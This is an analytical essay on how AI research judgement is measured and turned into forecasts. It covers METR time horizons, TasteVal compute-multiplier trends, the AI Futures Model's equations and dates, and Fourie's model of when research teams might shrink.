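On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement.

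### Well-specified tasks and real research

METR designs its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, so the task writer has already chosen the question and decided what counts as a good answer. The agent still needs some judgement to decide what to try next, for instance in a long debugging task where each repair may reveal a new fault. A rising horizon is therefore better evidence of progress in choosing the next step than of progress in choosing questions or evaluating finished work.

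METR's own results support this distinction. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from one date, so they show a gap in judgement but not how fast it is closing.

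Records from AI companies show a similar gap between benchmarks and daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam argues that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. If it grew as fast, doubling every four months, a 33-fold increase would take about 20 months.

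The apparent speed of AI progress may depend on the success rate required. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two hours and 13 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. These estimates are weak, because each curve rests on only two points and the 80% horizons lie far below the task lengths the figures cover. Still, they suggest that real research may differ from METR's benchmark, where the trends at 50% and 80% were similar. A laboratory can use an agent that succeeds half the time if it can check results easily, but otherwise it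 needs the higher rate.

### TasteVal's growth rates

*TasteVal* comes closer to measuring scientific judgement because it scores a model's choice of experiments, not its programming. From 2023 to 2025, the compute multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14.0 months. Sherburn and Jaffe estimate that it doubled every 3.0 months after the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

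Suppose a laboratory would stop consulting its experts once a model needed a tenth of the experimental computing they need, which is a multiplier of 10. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.3, so it would have to double log₂(10 ÷ 2.3), or 2.12, times. That takes about six months at the new rate and 30 months at the old one. The next table also uses the ends of the confidence intervals for the growth rate and Opus 5.5's present multiplier.

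| Doubling time | Months to 10 if the multiplier is now 1.15 | If it is now 2.30 | If it is now 4.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.0 months | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 5.0 months | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| 14.0 months | 44 | 30 | 17 |

Whether the faster rate continues matters more than either interval. But progress looks much slower when the same attempts are measured by the models' final scores, which compare their improvement with the best expert's regardless of speed. These scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant acceleration.

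Both trends can be true because the later hours of an attempt bring smaller gains. Suppose an expert achieves 50% of their final improvement after five hours, 70% after ten, 90% after 20 and all of it after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach the expert's five-hour result has a multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125. To double that multiplier, the model must raise its final score from 50% to 70% of the expert's. The next doubling requires a score of 90%, and the third requires 100%. If final scores double every 14.6 months, these three doublings take about seven, five and two months, so the multiplier's growth rate rises while the final score's stays constant.

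The real figures follow this pattern. From GPT-4 in June 2023 to GPT-5.2 about 30 months later, the multiplier rose about tenfold and the final score rose from 0.22 to 0.70. By Opus 5.5, about nine months after that, the multiplier had risen another eightfold, but the final score had risen only to 1.14.

The saving in computing is real, and it matters to a laboratory that is short of chips. But the 3.0 months do not prove that models' judgement itself began improving almost five times as fast in December 2025. The final scores do not rule out a smaller acceleration. Their most likely break also fell on 11 December 2025, but with eight tasks it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

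Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this difficulty affects every measure of AI. To say that progress has accelerated, we need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree is on a thermometer, and no AI benchmark has one. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's general capability index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 according to The Indian Express, which is a third answer for roughly the same period. The scales agree more on ranking than on the speed of progress. Both of *TasteVal*'s measures, for example, put Opus 5.5 ahead of the best expert attempts.

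### Whether the recent rate will last

The fast *TasteVal* trend rests on about 11 models released over nine months, and the slow one on about six models from the preceding two and a half years. Sherburn and Jaffe chose December 2025 as the break between the trends from the data. They tested each model's release date that left at least three models on either side, and picked the one where two separate lines improved most on the fit of a single line. This kind of search can find a break in random variation, so they also ran it on simulated data with no break. A break as strong as the one in the real data appeared in fewer than one in a thousand simulations.

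Repeating the search on 1,000 resampled versions of the data gave 11 December in 48% of them and usually a nearby release in the others. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months already includes this uncertainty. Leaving out the two newest models barely changed the doubling time, though it weakened the evidence for a break. The recent acceleration in the multiplier is therefore fairly well supported for these eight tasks, but these checks can't show that it will continue.

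A steeper trend can also be hard to tell from a single jump. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos with little other change in the rate of progress, but that including its unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more convincing. A steeper trend brings the predicted dates of distant capabilities forward by more than those of near ones, whereas a jump brings all later dates forward by the same amount.

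Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Suppose the compute multiplier follows an S-curve and is now 2.3, doubling every three months. With a ceiling of 20, it reaches 10 in about eight months, compared with six if growth stays exponential. With a ceiling of 11 it takes about 12 months, and with a ceiling of 9 it never reaches 10. The data so far are not enough to distinguish these curves. METR does not fit an S-curve to time horizons for a similar reason, because without any sign of slowing, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

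The models in *TasteVal* have succeeded by tuning and combining known methods, so the trend may slow if further progress requires new ideas. But Sherburn and Jaffe suspect that AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments well. If so, progress could speed up when they start.

Random variation in training sets a known ceiling on how well the models can predict an experiment's score, and they are about halfway to it. Sherburn and Jaffe fitted an S-curve on which the models get 90% of the way in October 2030, with an interval of October 2029 to December 2031. This skill helps in choosing experiments, and it appears to be improving over years, while the compute multiplier doubles in months.

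Extrapolation can also be too cautious. One research team used data up to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models, meaning the length of task they could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. However, Astra came close to the top of the test, so its horizon could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. When a test saturates like this, forecasters can't measure current ability precisely, and the old trend is no longer a reliable guide.

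### The missing threshold

The tenfold threshold in the *TasteVal* example is arbitrary. Doubling it to 20 would add three months at the new rate or 14 months at the old one. The trend passed a threshold of 1, where a model matches the best expert attempt, about three and a half months before Opus 5.5. Yet laboratories still employ people to choose experiments, and some of them may well improve on what Opus 5.5 would do alone.

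The present value is uncertain in the same way when used to forecast real research. Withholding the scoring method in *TasteVal* roughly halved both models' multipliers. A halving delays the forecast by one doubling time, which is only three months if models improve as fast on messy problems as on clean ones. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, which gives no sign that the rates of improvement differ, but a test of two models on four tasks would be very unlikely to detect a difference.

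The multiplier compares a model with an expert working alone, so it can't show by itself when people stop adding value. An experiment could look for the number the formula needs by pairing experts with increasingly strong models to direct *TasteVal* attempts, and recording when the pairs stop beating the models alone.

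## Models that turn research judgement into dates

An extrapolated trend leaves out a feedback loop. If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research again. Some forecasters have built models of this loop in which AI's research judgement partly determines how fast AI improves. The most detailed is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

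The model describes AI research at a leading company in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until an Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff. In the second, AI gains research taste, which the group defines as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning its lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice their lead over the median professional.

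Of these milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher most closely matches the end of the human advantage. The group says such an AI would make every human researcher obsolete, which would be true only if people stopped adding value once AI matched the best of them.

### From coding to a rate of progress

The model measures capability by effective compute, E. This is the computing power a company would need to train an equally good AI model with today's methods. It grows when companies use more computing power and when research makes their software more efficient:

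E = training compute × S

where S is software efficiency. As E rises, AI can do more of the coding tasks, but the tasks it can't do hold back the rest. Coding labour L and experimental computing C, each adjusted for diminishing returns, combine into experiment throughput X:

X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the forecasters' median for ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, so a laboratory with unlimited coders would still be limited by its chips. The forecasters are very unsure how much unlimited coding would speed up research, and their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times.

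Research taste T then multiplies the throughput:

research effort = T × X

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

Doubling T doubles the progress a laboratory makes from the same experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

### How the model puts a number on taste

The model assumes that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of unusually good researchers. For a researcher z standard deviations above the median,

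T = 3.70^(z ÷ 3.09)

The median researcher has a taste of 1, and one researcher in a thousand has a taste of 3.70 or more. AI has a position on the same scale, which rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

z for AI = slope × log E + constant

In the forecasters' model, AI taste grows as a power of effective compute until it nears a ceiling. They estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

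In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the laboratory's taste is the average of what results:

laboratory's taste = average of max(human T, AI T)

This rule determines how much people add at each level of AI taste.

| AI's taste matches | AI alone | People and AI together | Added by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | – | 1.09 | – |
| The median researcher | 1.00 | 1.23 | 23% |
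| The 90th percentile | 1.72 | 1.76 | 2% |
| The 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 | Almost nothing |

By this calculation, people add almost nothing once AI reaches the 90th percentile, well before it matches the best of them. This result depends heavily on averaging taste across the laboratory. If three researchers in a thousand set the direction for everyone else, together they account for only about 1% of the average, even if each has a taste of 3.70. If the laboratory's taste were instead that of its best director, an AI at the 90th percentile would not improve it, whereas the averaging rule gives a 61% increase. The model's developers had planned to replace the average but ran out of time.

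The model also leaves out the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other. In the model, a researcher with worse taste than the AI adds nothing, but in practice they might still catch some of the AI's mistakes. Both simplifications probably make the modelled human contribution fade too early.

The formula is mostly guesswork beyond the human range. Without the ceiling, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 45, and nobody knows whether ideas can be that much better. Even within the human range, the developers checked the curve's shape with a survey of 12 respondents.

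### When better taste alone would speed up progress

A taste-only singularity is a period in which each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last because taste improves, without more computing or better coding. It happens in the model if m is greater than β, where m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles.

Suppose β is 0.5, so that doubling software efficiency makes further progress 1.41 times as hard. If m is 0.4, taste improves by a factor of 1.32 over the same period, and the growth rate falls by 7%. If m is 0.6, taste improves by a factor of 1.52, and the growth rate rises by 7%. Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on a small difference in how fast taste improves. In December 2025, 38% of simulations using the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, produced a taste-only singularity.

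*TasteVal*, in which models directed experiments in competition with experts, gave the first direct measurement of how fast AI taste improves. Sherburn and Jaffe compared its results with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that AI taste doubles about every eight ECI points. In *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier had doubled every 4.6 points since GPT-5.2. Putting the faster rate into the model changed its results considerably:

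| Result | Kokotajlo's parameters | With *TasteVal*'s rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

The faster rate would also shorten the time AI needs to overtake human researchers. Kokotajlo puts top researchers' taste at about four times the median, which is two doublings. At the August pace of 15 ECI points a year, AI would go from matching the median researcher to matching the top ones in about 13 months by his estimate and seven months by *TasteVal*'s.

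Sherburn and Jaffe call the substitution a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues, and that what holds for small experiments on one chip also holds for the largest ones. It also assumes that AI is improving just as fast at the parts of taste that *TasteVal* doesn't measure, such as choosing problems. If those parts improve more slowly, the substitution overstates the pace of progress.

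The measured rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's estimate. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, about half as fast as he assumes, and the models' final scores show no acceleration. Lifland, who had seen early results from *TasteVal*, raised his slope only from 2.1 to 2.3, and Kokotajlo left his at 3. The substitution shows how much the forecast depends on the growth of taste, but it is weak evidence for the date 2028.9.

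*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, finds that the feedback from AI progress to research effort is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. According to Sherburn and Jaffe's summary, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 17% to sustain it, but Cunningham and his co-authors estimate an increase of about 9%. They left research taste to future work.

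When Sherburn and Jaffe added *TasteVal*'s rate to that model, the feedback became strong enough over most of the range that Cunningham and his co-authors consider plausible. But this calculation assumes that AI has already replaced people in research, so that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the feedback is strong enough only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, it is not strong enough anywhere in the range.

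### The forecasters' latest dates

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to about four. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

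Both that requirement and the future shape of the trend are guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that a single parameter, which controls whether horizon growth speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model does not separate taste from coding, so its date of about 2032 for 99% automation is not an estimate of when AI will match human judgement, and the remaining 1% of the work might include choosing research directions.

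In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20:

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

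That calculation points to about May 2028. But the present uplift could be anywhere from 1.04, METR's lowest figure, to 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Overall, the forecasters' dates moved slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%.

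On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published another update, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In the model, the intelligence explosion begins after AI has made human researchers obsolete. If the term has the same meaning in the title, the forecasters now expect humans to lose their advantage in AI research by 2027.

### How AI 2027 has compared with events

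The words "after all" refer to *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by then. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered that the single most likely year.

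Events have moved more slowly than in the scenario. The group estimated their pace at about 65% of the scenario's in early 2026 and about 70–90% in August. At 75%, an event the scenario places 12 months ahead would take 16 months. Some of the increase may come from changes in method, since the group dropped some older predictions from the August comparison.

These averages also combine very different measures, including benchmark scores, data centres and revenue. In the first comparison, AI's speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The group attributes part of this gap to having overestimated the speed-up at the start. Still, the scenario was far off on one of the measures that matter most for its later dates, because the early arrival of superintelligence in the scenario depends on faster research.

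Correcting the model has sometimes moved the dates more than new evidence did. The December 2025 version predicted a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The earlier model left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up that research in the years before a superhuman coder arrived. By the following April, faster progress had moved the dates more than a year earlier. Revisions of this size are a good reason not to rely on a date to within a year or two.

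### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August, the group has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, it hadn't settled whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, and some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The earlier and later forecasts are therefore not strictly comparable.

Companies have already slowed down on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

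If a forecast assumes no slowdown, we have to estimate the chance of one to get an overall forecast. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. The median date moves past mid-2028, even though what is technically possible hasn't changed.

The delay also depends on which work stops. If a company pauses training but its researchers keep running small experiments, they can use what they learn when training resumes, so a two-month pause may delay progress by less than two months. A limit on all computing would slow the experiments too. The August version of the model simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to help the group estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing available for AI development.

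A slowdown makes the forecasts harder to check. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2031 after two years of restrictions, a median of mid-2028 could still have been reasonable. To judge the forecast, we would need to estimate how far AI would have got without the restrictions.

### When research teams might start to shrink

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, dates a different event, when AI makes research teams smaller. He models a laboratory as a leader who supplies the judgement and members who carry out the work. AI makes that work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more projects, but AI also does a growing share of the members' tasks. Team size can therefore rise and then fall, with at most one peak.

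If AI could eventually do all of the members' tasks, the peak comes when the share it actually does reaches

s* = (b − r) ÷ (b(1 − r))

where r is the cost of an AI task relative to a human one, and b measures how strongly output responds to more execution. Fourie's benchmark values are r = 0.10 and b = 0.6, which put the peak at about 93%.

| Share of tasks AI does | Work the laboratory takes on (start = 1) | Members (start = 1) |
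|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 93% | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

These team sizes assume fixed wages and prices, so they are not realistic predictions. The pattern is more useful because it shows that a team could keep growing until AI did nearly all of its execution. Growing research teams are therefore poor evidence that AI is not replacing researchers' work.

To put a date on the peak, Fourie converts METR's time horizon into the share of research tasks that AI can do. If the typical task takes a person seven hours, the 93% share requires a horizon of about 88 hours. His simulations vary these assumptions and produce three sets of dates:

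| Assumption about adoption | Median date of peak | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories use AI as soon as it is capable | 2027.2 | 2026.4–2028.1 |
| The effect on teams comes 0.5 to 2 years later | 2028.5 | 2027.4–2029.6 |
| AI never does more than 80–100% of the tasks | 2028.6, if there is a peak | 2027.5–2030.2 |

Under the last assumption, team size peaks in only half the simulations. The dates also apply only where execution needs no physical work. With the benchmark values, teams grow towards a limit and never shrink if people must always do more than about 7% of the tasks, as in most laboratory science.

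Fourie found no detectable effect of AI on team size through 2025 in the records of 2,279 lead researchers, but researchers only began using coding agents widely at the end of that year. He proposes to test the forecast on papers in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science published up to the end of 2029. If AI is doing a large enough share of the work in those fields by then and the number of authors per paper has not peaked, either the model or one of the assumptions behind its dates is wrong.

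A peak would show that AI was replacing the people who carry out research, but not that AI had better judgement than the people who direct it. Fourie's model holds the leader's judgement fixed and always leaves one person in charge. His dates are therefore closer in meaning to dates for the Automated Coder than to dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.
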